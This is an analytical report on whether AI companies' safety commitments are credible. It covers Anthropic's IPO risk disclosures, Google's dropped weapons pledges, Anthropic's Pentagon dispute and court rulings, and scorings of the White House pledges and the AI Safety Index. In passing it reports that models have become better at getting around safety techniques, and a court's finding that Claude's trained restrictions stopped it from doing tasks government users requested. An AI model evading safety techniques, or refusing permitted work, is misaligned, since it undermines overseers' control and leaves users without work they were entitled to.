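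This gives lawyers a reason to list risks generously. A company loses little by warning of a disaster that never happens, but it may owe shareholders a great deal of money if it fails to mention one that does. The same purpose explains the odd tone of these warnings, which have to end with the effect on the business. Ortutay quotes a warning that models developing too quickly for adequate safety measures "could adversely affect our business". *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, a sarcastic blog post by Carpenter (2026), compares the style to that of corporate defence attorneys fighting injury suits.

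Warning investors about a risk does not protect a company completely, because shareholders may still be able to sue if the warning presents an existing problem as a future possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook over an annual report that said user data might be misused, although Cambridge Analytica had already obtained the data.

The warning about humanity is therefore a weak signal by the costly-signal test, because a company would have legal reasons to print it whether it believed the warning or thought it far-fetched. Promising that the safeguards will hold would have been riskier, because investors might sue if Anthropic had no basis for the promise. The passages about the present are more informative, such as the admission that models have become better at getting around safety techniques. Anthropic would have gained nothing by including that admission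 if it were false, and it has little reason to advertise it on its website.

### Safety and business customers

Businesses have financial reasons to want safe AI, whether or not their managers worry about human extinction. A bank or hospital can lose money if a model leaks confidential data or takes an unapproved action. OpenAI tells business customers that it does not train models on their data by default, and De and colleagues treat this as part of how the company presents itself as responsible. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the 12 months to September 2026, including about 250 that each brought in more than $10 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

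The website The State of AI argues that even Anthropic's talk of existential risk has served as "product differentiation", because it marks the company out as the safety-conscious alternative to OpenAI. The site offers no evidence that customers chose Claude for this reason, but the claim is plausible, partly because people use "safe" in different senses. A buyer may take it to mean confidential and reliable, while Anthropic's researchers may mean that a future model will not escape human control. A company that improves confidentiality and reliability can therefore also appear better at keeping its models under control.

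Safety can also drive customers away. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon, which began when the company refused to allow some military and surveillance uses of its models, may lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. It also says a safety incident could harm its reputation, which gives it a commercial reason to prevent accidents that customers would notice. That reason is weaker for dangers that would show up only years later or mostly harm people who are not customers.

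### Promises and the people who can change them

On its Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices, Anthropic describes how it is "meeting and working towards our voluntary commitments". The main one is its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it published in September 2023 and has since revised, including its pause commitment. Anthropic could be sued for describing the policy falsely in a prospectus, although describing it there does not make it a contract with shareholders.

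An amendment of 2 November shows how this can produce information. Rijo reports that Anthropic added that, by its internal estimates, it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This means its models might soon speed up the company's own research enough to trigger further safety rules. But in the October version, in a passage Carpenter quotes, the company had warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". Rules triggered by a threshold give less protection if the company may notice the threshold only after passing it.

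Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly urged AI companies to "pace the frontier" by coordinating to slow progress. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't do this on its own. He notes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but wants the other measures to apply to the whole industry. He also identifies its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. The two positions are compatible if slowing down alone would only let a less careful company take the lead. But an investor who reads the filing has little reason to expect Anthropic to slow down on its own.

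Anthropic's spending commitments make such a sacrifice harder. The company has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, according to Rijo. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was just under $17 billion, so at that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, although the company is growing fast and the payments extend over many years. Patell and Guest warn that the gain from breaking a promise can grow over time, which applies here because Anthropic must keep selling better models to pay these bills.

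The company's legal structure pulls the other way. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Two groups hold most of the formal power:

- Anthropic's seven co-founders, through one special share, will have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. That is enough to win an ordinary vote even if every other shareholder is against them.
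- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders' votes decide the remaining seats.

Anthropic warns investors that this structure may make it difficult for them to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Shareholders who dislike an expensive safety promise will therefore struggle to force the company to drop it. At least as far as votes are concerned, this weakens Hermle and Leicht's argument that financial backers will not tolerate such promises. Shareholders will also struggle to make the founders keep a promise. Mowshowitz points out that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees side with them, and he thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic's promises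 are therefore well protected from outside investors but depend heavily on its founders.

### Did Anthropic mean its warnings?

The prospectus can be read as confirming the public warnings. Critics have long suspected AI companies of talking about extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract from present harms, or to win regulation that shuts out smaller competitors. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), published 11 days before the filing, rejects all three explanations. Alexander argues that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts with no stake in those companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

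Alexander's evidence of sincerity is good. The prospectus adds only a little to it, because a company has legal reasons to print the warning even if it doesn't believe it. But the prospectus does rule out the simplest kind of double-dealing, in which a company frightens the public while assuring investors that there is nothing to worry about.

Mowshowitz thinks the same prospectus plays down the danger. He notes that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business, and that it also understates its willingness to pay for safety. If he is right about the last point, the prospectus is misleading in an unusual way, because Anthropic is hiding sacrifices it is prepared to make, perhaps because investors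 might not welcome them.

Journalists who called the risk section extraordinary were comparing it with other companies' prospectuses, while Mowshowitz compared it with what Anthropic's leaders say they believe. According to Nolan, Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A reader who took that figure seriously would expect existential risk to dominate the document, but it is one item among dozens, alongside the difficulty of keeping key staff.

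Anthropic's public statements are also sometimes milder than what it tells investors. In September 2026 the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, a hostile account, complains that Amodei changed the subject and came closest to answering when he called the chance of things going wrong "not all that high". If that account is fair, television viewers heard a milder warning than investors read a month later.

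## Google's AI Principles and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon

A company's ethical limits can cost it a great deal of money when a military customer wants what the company has promised not to supply. Google adopted limits on weapons and surveillance in 2018, under pressure from its staff, and dropped them in 2025. Anthropic held to two limits in early 2026, and the US government responded by trying to shut it out of federal business.

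### Project Maven and the 2018 pledges

Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, used AI to identify vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage. When journalists revealed in March 2018 that Google was involved, the company said its software only flagged images for people to review. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, for a policy of never building warfare technology. The letter began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen employees resigned. In June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract.

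Managers had told employees that the contract was worth only $9 million, but leaked emails showed that Google's sales staff expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. In another leaked email, Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, urged colleagues to avoid any mention of AI when they publicized the deal. Google did not yet have a public rule about what it would build.

Pichai published that rule, the AI Principles, on 7 June 2018. They set out seven aims, such as being socially beneficial, and four kinds of AI that Google would not pursue. Two of the four bear on military work:

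- weapons, or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people
- technologies that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"

These pledges were narrower than what the employees had asked for. Pichai said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The weapons pledge clearly ruled out a program that guides missiles, but probably not a general-purpose cloud service that an army also uses to choose targets, because causing injury isn't the service's principal purpose. It was arguable whether the pledge ruled out even Maven, as long as people reviewed the images. The surveillance pledge was even harder to apply because Google did not list the norms it had in mind.

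The principles may have cost Google some revenue that autumn, when it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit the principles, and that parts of the contract required security certifications it did not have. Because Google was unlikely to win, it gave up less than the $10 billion figure suggests.

It was harder to judge whether Google kept its weapons pledge in Project Nimbus, a contract of about $1.2 billion under which Google and Amazon have supplied cloud computing to the Israeli government since 2021. Google said it did not aim the service at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Some of its employees didn't believe this, and in 2024 the company fired dozens of protesters, accusing them of disrupting its offices. Outsiders could not settle the dispute because they could not see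 how the Israeli government used the service.

### The advisory council and the Ethical AI team

On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), eight outsiders who would consider hard questions under its AI Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness. Its members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who also sat on the European Commission's expert group, and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove James over her statements on transgender people and immigration, and one council member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, saying that it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

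The council's design met none of the three conditions of power (coping with uncertainty for the rest of the company, being hard to replace, and being central to its work). Members were unpaid and were to meet four times a year, which would have left them little time to follow projects. They might have warned Google about how the public would react to a product, but product teams were free to ignore their advice, so the council would not have managed that uncertainty for anyone. Google could also do without the council, since no product stopped when it disappeared.

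The council lasted nine days, which is too short to judge what its members might have achieved by persuasion. There is no sign that Google dissolved it to escape its advice, since the protest was about who sat on it. Google also had some reason to invite a conservative if it wanted a range of political views. But on these terms the council could not have stopped anything, however long it lasted. Google's 2018 decision not to sell general-purpose facial recognition until it had worked through the policy questions is better evidence that the principles affected its products, because the company held back something that competitors were selling.

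Google also employed ethics researchers, including Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team. In 2020 Gebru co-wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they learn from their training text. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She asked, among other things, to know who had reviewed it, and said that if Google did not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. She also sent colleagues an email criticizing the company's record on diversity.

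In December, Google told Gebru that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. She says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, wrote that reviewers had one day instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper left out research on reducing energy use and bias. Members of her team replied that Google often approved papers at short notice. Pichai later apologized to staff because the episode had led some of them to question their place at the company.

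Mitchell used an automated script to search her work email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google suspended Mitchell's account in January 2021 and fired her in February, saying she had copied confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender and about Gebru's dismissal.

These accounts conflict on whether the two women were punished for their research or for their behavior, and much of the evidence is internal to Google. The accounts agree that managers could stop the ethics team from publishing under the company's name, and neither side describes the team as able to stop a language model.

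### Google drops the pledges

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue. James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave two main reasons, that AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used and that there was now a global competition to lead in it. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security".

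Google had some right to change its principles, since Pichai had said in 2018 that the company would adapt its approach as it learned, and it gave its new reasons publicly. But the new principles are much less protective. Google now promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, which allows any lawful weapon. Google cited competition between democracies and their rivals, which is an argument for building weapons but does not explain why a company in a democracy needs to be free to carry out surveillance that violates international norms.

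Google has since become a substantial military supplier. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million, on the same terms as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and that December Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, lists Google DeepMind among companies that "previously banned military applications" and now seek defence partnerships. This overstates Google's old policy, which never banned all military work, but correctly describes the shift towards defence work. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said "Boy oh boy has that changed" about the industry's former reluctance in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

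Over seven years, what Google stood to lose by keeping its weapons pledge grew from a contract that managers described as worth $9 million to a place in the entire government market for AI. Only Google could enforce the pledge, and when it dropped it, the company faced criticism but no penalty it could not easily bear.

### Anthropic's two limits

By the time Google dropped its pledges, Anthropic was already working for the military. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had special versions called Claude Gov, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and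 lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means weapons that attack without a person making the final decision.

These limits were narrower than Google's in 2018. Anthropic did not object to surveillance of foreigners, or to helping build or aim a weapon if a human decides to fire. The limits were also purely contractual, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

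In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that similar wording go into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

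Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. On 26 February Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

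About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Such a ban would have affected far more than defence work, since the Pentagon's suppliers include many large firms that buy AI for other purposes.

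OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater" and much of OpenAI's and the Pentagon's messaging "straight up lies". OpenAI had just taken business from his company. The district court did not need to decide whether he was right.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. The California case concerned the president's order, Hegseth's ban on dealing with the company, and its designation as a supply chain risk under a 2010 procurement law. The court provisionally blocked these measures in March. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic. She found that the measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, that the government had denied it a fair process, and that it did not meet the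 legal definition of a supply chain risk. She noted that the Pentagon could still choose any AI supplier it liked. Lin permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures, CBS News reported in *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

She based much of her reasoning on the government's conduct. Officials first warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but later conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal designation, Emil Michael, the official who had written the case against the company, emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

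The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to a second designation under a 2018 law on supply chain security. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained" risk of financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military buys AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one.

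Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. As Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way. The majority disagreed with Lin on free speech. In its view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

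The two courts described some of the same events very differently. The refused tasks that Lin discussed involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. She found only that an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the military operation, and that Amodei had then told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

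The Pentagon's argument has a practical difficulty behind it, whatever one thinks of the Pentagon's conduct. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had offered to consider exceptions to the limits if the Pentagon called them in real time. An officer in the middle of an operation would not want to depend on that phone call. This difficulty is a reason to buy from someone else, as Lin said the Pentagon could, but a poor reason to forbid contractors from using Claude for unrelated work.

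Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed smaller panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. No later ruling had appeared by early December. The label still bars the military and its contractors from using Claude, while Lin's order protects Anthropic from the wider ban.

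### Was the refusal a costly signal?

The contract was the smallest part of what Anthropic stood to lose by refusing. Its main agreement with the Pentagon, signed in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million over two years. That is little more than one day's revenue at the company's third-quarter 2026 rate, though Anthropic was much smaller when it refused. Whether it lost even this business is less clear than most accounts suggest. Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but government lawyers told Lin that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts.

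The wider measures could have cost Anthropic far more. In evidence that the government did not rebut, the company estimated that they would remove 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic gave these figures while asking a court for protection, so it had an incentive to make the damage look large. Most of the predicted losses never happened, because Lin blocked the measures within a month.

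Anthropic also made some gains. Within days of the president's order, Claude was the most popular free app in Apple's US store. Employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, which suggests that the refusal won it goodwill among the people it most wants to hire. Its market valuation also rose, and the government's lawyers used this to argue that the company had suffered no lasting harm. Lin answered that the injunction had restored normal business, so the rise did not show what would happen without the injunction. AI companies were also growing quickly in 2026 for other reasons, and none of this evidence isolates the effect of the dispute.

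The refusal was still a credible signal of Anthropic's commitment to the two limits, even if it later proved profitable. Hegseth had told Anthropic's leaders two days before Amodei's statement what would happen if they refused, so they knew that they were risking billions of dollars and a public fight with the president. A company that valued the limits only as publicity would probably have agreed to wording that satisfied the Pentagon, especially since Michael was still offering drafts.

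Anthropic may have refused out of self-interest. It sells itself as the careful AI company, and it might have lost staff and customers by giving in publicly. It may also have expected a court to block the threatened label, because officials had designed it for hostile foreign suppliers and had never raised such a risk about Anthropic before the dispute became public. Both considerations make the refusal less of a sacrifice, but Anthropic still took a risk, because it could not know how the courts would rule, and one eventually ruled against it.

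Google's decision in 2018 and Anthropic's in 2026 both involved sacrifice, but Google gave up only a small contract that its own staff had already made difficult to keep. Anthropic kept its limits after its customer had made doing so expensive, which is stronger evidence of commitment to those two limits. It is weak evidence of whether the company would sacrifice as much for a promise about testing or about delaying a product.

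The government's response also changes what other companies can expect. Promises are easier to believe when companies are penalized for breaking them, but here the government penalized Anthropic for keeping one. Trade associations representing government contractors told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without warning. A supplier could reasonably decide not to publish any limits on military use.

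### What Anthropic's limits allowed

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements" despite these two limits. Their main example was the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, which reportedly killed around 120 children during the US military campaign there. Press reports had linked Claude to the strike. When journalists asked Amodei about it, he conceded he did not know how the military had used the system, but said the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. The reviewers called on Anthropic to adopt stronger safeguards for military use.

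The institute is not neutral. Axios points out that it has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The link to Minab has also been reported but not established. But the criticism doesn't depend on either point, because Amodei accepts in his answer that Anthropic's limits would permit such a use.

His answer is probably correct under the terms Anthropic set. An officer who approves a target does not break a limit on fully autonomous weapons, even if the target is a school and the officer relied on software to find it. How much the approval protects anyone depends on how long the officer had and what other information they could check. The limits don't set requirements for either, so a hurried approval still satisfies them.

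Amodei did not know, as he admitted, because the limits existed only in a contract. If officials had broken one, the company would have learned of it only from the officials, a contractor or the press.

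## The 2023 White House pledges and the scoring of companies

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the same eight promises to the White House, so outsiders can compare how well each company kept them. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The companies promised to:

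1. test their models for dangerous flaws, using both their own staff and outside experts (red teaming)
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments
3. protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it)
4. encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses, for instance by paying rewards
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for instance with watermarks
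6. report publicly on their models' abilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses
7. give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. develop AI to help with major problems such as climate change and cancer

The document was three pages long and included no penalties or way of checking compliance. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could sign it without changing the products it already sold.

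### Turning a promise into a question

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight pledges into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the document, and marked every company pass or fail on each one. A company passed only if material it had published by the end of 2024, rather than leaks or press reports, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

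The second pledge shows how much interpretation this took. The companies had promised to "work toward information sharing" with governments. Almost any contact with an official might qualify, and a company that had shared nothing could say it was still working towards it. Wang and colleagues replaced the phrase with four conditions:

- The information is not already public.
- It concerns safety risks, the abilities of models, or attempts to get around safeguards.
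- The main purpose of sharing it is to make AI safer.
- The company shares it on its own initiative, through a lasting arrangement.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed on sharing safety information, because each had signed an agreement that let the US AI Safety Institute test its models. Stability AI, Salesforce and Palantir failed. Stability AI had taken part in a US Senate forum on AI, but it had not initiated the contact and the contact did not continue. Salesforce had published more than 20 articles that officials might find useful, but anyone could read them. Palantir does a great deal of business with the US government, but selling software did not count as sharing safety information.

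These conditions are sensible, but the White House did not write them, and a company could keep its literal promise and still fail the indicator. Other indicators were much easier. All 16 companies passed the one on joining a forum for safety standards because they all belonged to the same government consortium.

Two of the researchers marked every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6%. Two people marking at random would have agreed about half the time, because about half the final marks were passes, so the rubric left a good deal to judgement. The whole team settled the other 117 decisions by discussion and published a reason for every mark, so readers can dispute individual marks.

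### Why the scores differ so much

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). No other company scored above 53%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. Palantir accounts for the difference. It passes all three security indicators in the detailed scores because it does not develop frontier models, but the introduction lists it among 11 companies that scored zero. Among the other companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, passing two of the three indicators.

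Companies that did not generate audio or images also automatically passed the indicators on watermarking. Anthropic earned all four of its watermarking points this way. Without those indicators, it would have passed 20 of 26, or 77%, level with Google.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. But the July group consisted of the six forum members and Inflection, which scored 37%, so signing early doesn't seem to explain much on its own.

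Forum members also earned points directly for their membership, which the researchers accepted as evidence for two indicators on sharing information. That accounts for about 7 points of the 34-point gap. Much of the rest probably reflects differences in the companies' businesses. The forum's members are large developers of the kind of model the pledges describe, while Scale AI, for example, tests other companies' models and had little to report about its own.

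The scores can't show whether the pledges changed anything. All 16 companies passed the indicator on reporting what their models can do, but a company that wants to sell a model would do that anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring signatories to report after six months on what they did for each commitment, partly so that outsiders can see whether the companies changed their behavior.

The researchers disagreed with some companies' accounts of their own compliance. Meta said it had met the pledge on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted this only as public reporting. Salesforce took credit for a scheme that rewards people who find security flaws, but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. These two claims are better evidence of safetywashing than a low score, because the companies said they had kept their promises and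 their published evidence did not show that they had.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on a wider range of practices, whether or not the companies promised to follow them. The fourth edition of its AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June and sent companies a survey. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew, and the institute averaged the grades.

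| Company | White House pledges (Wang and colleagues) | AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the index) | 77% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | did not sign | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | did not sign | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | did not sign | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | did not sign | F (0.47) |
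| Mistral | did not sign | F (0.33) |

The same three companies lead both scorings, with Meta behind them. The scorings differ only in whether OpenAI or Anthropic comes first. The index leaves out Microsoft and Amazon.

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades. On the usual American scale, Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B−, and OpenAI was 0.02 short of a C+, which starts at 2.3. The index gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text, so the company's apparent fall from a C+ in the previous edition shows very little. The gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is large by either measure.

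Existential safety was the weakest domain. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. Reviewers objected that four companies, including Anthropic, had weakened their promises to pause development.

### Words and conduct

The reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do not act in line with their leaders' public statements about safety. Most of the evidence in the index's grading sheets concerns lobbying. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has said the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. Google opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill with safety rules for AI developers, and industry groups that represent it opposed later bills in California and Illinois.

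Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate in 2023 for federal licensing and outside audits. Two years later he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, helped set up Leading the Future, a political group that has raised more than $125 million and opposes rules such as compulsory testing before release. OpenAI says it does not fund such groups directly.

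Elon Musk told a jury in 2026 that AI "could kill us all". He had personally supported SB 1047, but his company xAI took no public position on the safety bills that followed it in California, New York or Illinois. Reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

The case against xAI is the strongest of the three because it concerns what the company does about its own models. Lobbying is harder to interpret, since a trade association may take a position that one of its members dislikes, and a company can sincerely want national rules while opposing state ones. Anthropic also prefers federal rules, though it endorsed the California and Illinois bills. Altman's change is harder to explain by a preference for federal rules, because he asked for federal licensing and then opposed a requirement for government approval.

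The index sometimes uses this evidence carelessly. It criticizes OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53, but the grading sheet given to reviewers lists "no public stance" on the bill. The reviewers may have had in mind a letter, cited in the sheet, in which OpenAI asked California to align its rules with federal and global ones. OpenAI later endorsed the Illinois bill.

Meta's whistleblower protection policy received reasonable marks for quality, but reviewers lowered the company's governance grade because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

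### What the scores reward

Both scorings depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, but they treat missing information differently. Wang and colleagues failed companies that published nothing about how they protect their model weights, while the Future of Life Institute left the subject out because companies so rarely disclose it. Neither method shows whether the weights are safe. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies have a good reason not to reveal their defences to potential thieves, but point out that at least one company met each security indicator.

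In the index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received their best grades for information sharing and their worst for existential safety. Publishing more documents would therefore raise a company's average even if its products stayed the same. The Future of Life Institute encourages this to some extent by listing ways for companies to improve their scores "with relatively modest effort", which for several companies include publishing a whistleblower policy. Such a policy may protect staff, but publishing one takes little effort and is weak evidence of safety practice until someone uses it.

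Being candid can also hurt a company. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to its own staff's use of a model, and it admitted that the testing did not finish until after a period of broad internal use. Reviewers criticized OpenAI for this, while companies that disclosed nothing about this avoided that criticism.

The institute can't independently verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. For example, Anthropic and Meta answered in the survey that they had put most of their safety frameworks into practice. The index records those answers as evidence, although a company that had done much less could have given the same answer.

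The weighting is also a matter of judgement. Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, whether it has four indicators or ten. If reviewers weighed indicators equally within a domain, an indicator on safety frameworks would be worth about 4% of the overall score and one on information sharing less than 2%. But reviewers may weigh them as they like. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the seven reviewers disagreed.

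### The institute's own views

Two of the index's 37 indicators concern the institute's own activities. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. These indicators probably have little effect on the totals, but the second measures agreement with a campaign more than safety practice.

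Some reviewers are campaigners. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which advocates AI regulation, and David Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in comments published by the Future of Life Institute. A panel like this is likely to give low grades for existential safety. Its views may explain part, but not all, of why Anthropic scored eight times as much as Mistral overall. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, dismisses warnings of extreme risk as "distraction tactics", which counts against the company in the index.

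Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open models. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so businesses can adapt the models and add the safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that open models are a check on that risk because outsiders can examine them.

The objection is partly valid. One indicator is whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which a company that releases its model's weights can hardly do. Outsiders can also study an open model without asking permission, but no indicator in the index directly rewards this.

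But openness does not explain most of Mistral's grade. The company could publish a safety framework and a whistleblower policy and still release its weights. It promised a framework at the Seoul summit in 2024, but by June 2026 Mistral and Z.ai were the only two of the seven Seoul signatories in the index that had not published one. Both companies broke a promise that had a deadline, regardless of one's views on open models or human extinction.

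### Other rankings, and whether they change anything

Several other projects compare AI companies. SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, rates their published safety frameworks and updated its ratings in July 2026. Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, which covers companies' work on catastrophic risks, and AI Safety Claims, which examines what companies say about that work. Both were last updated in September 2025.

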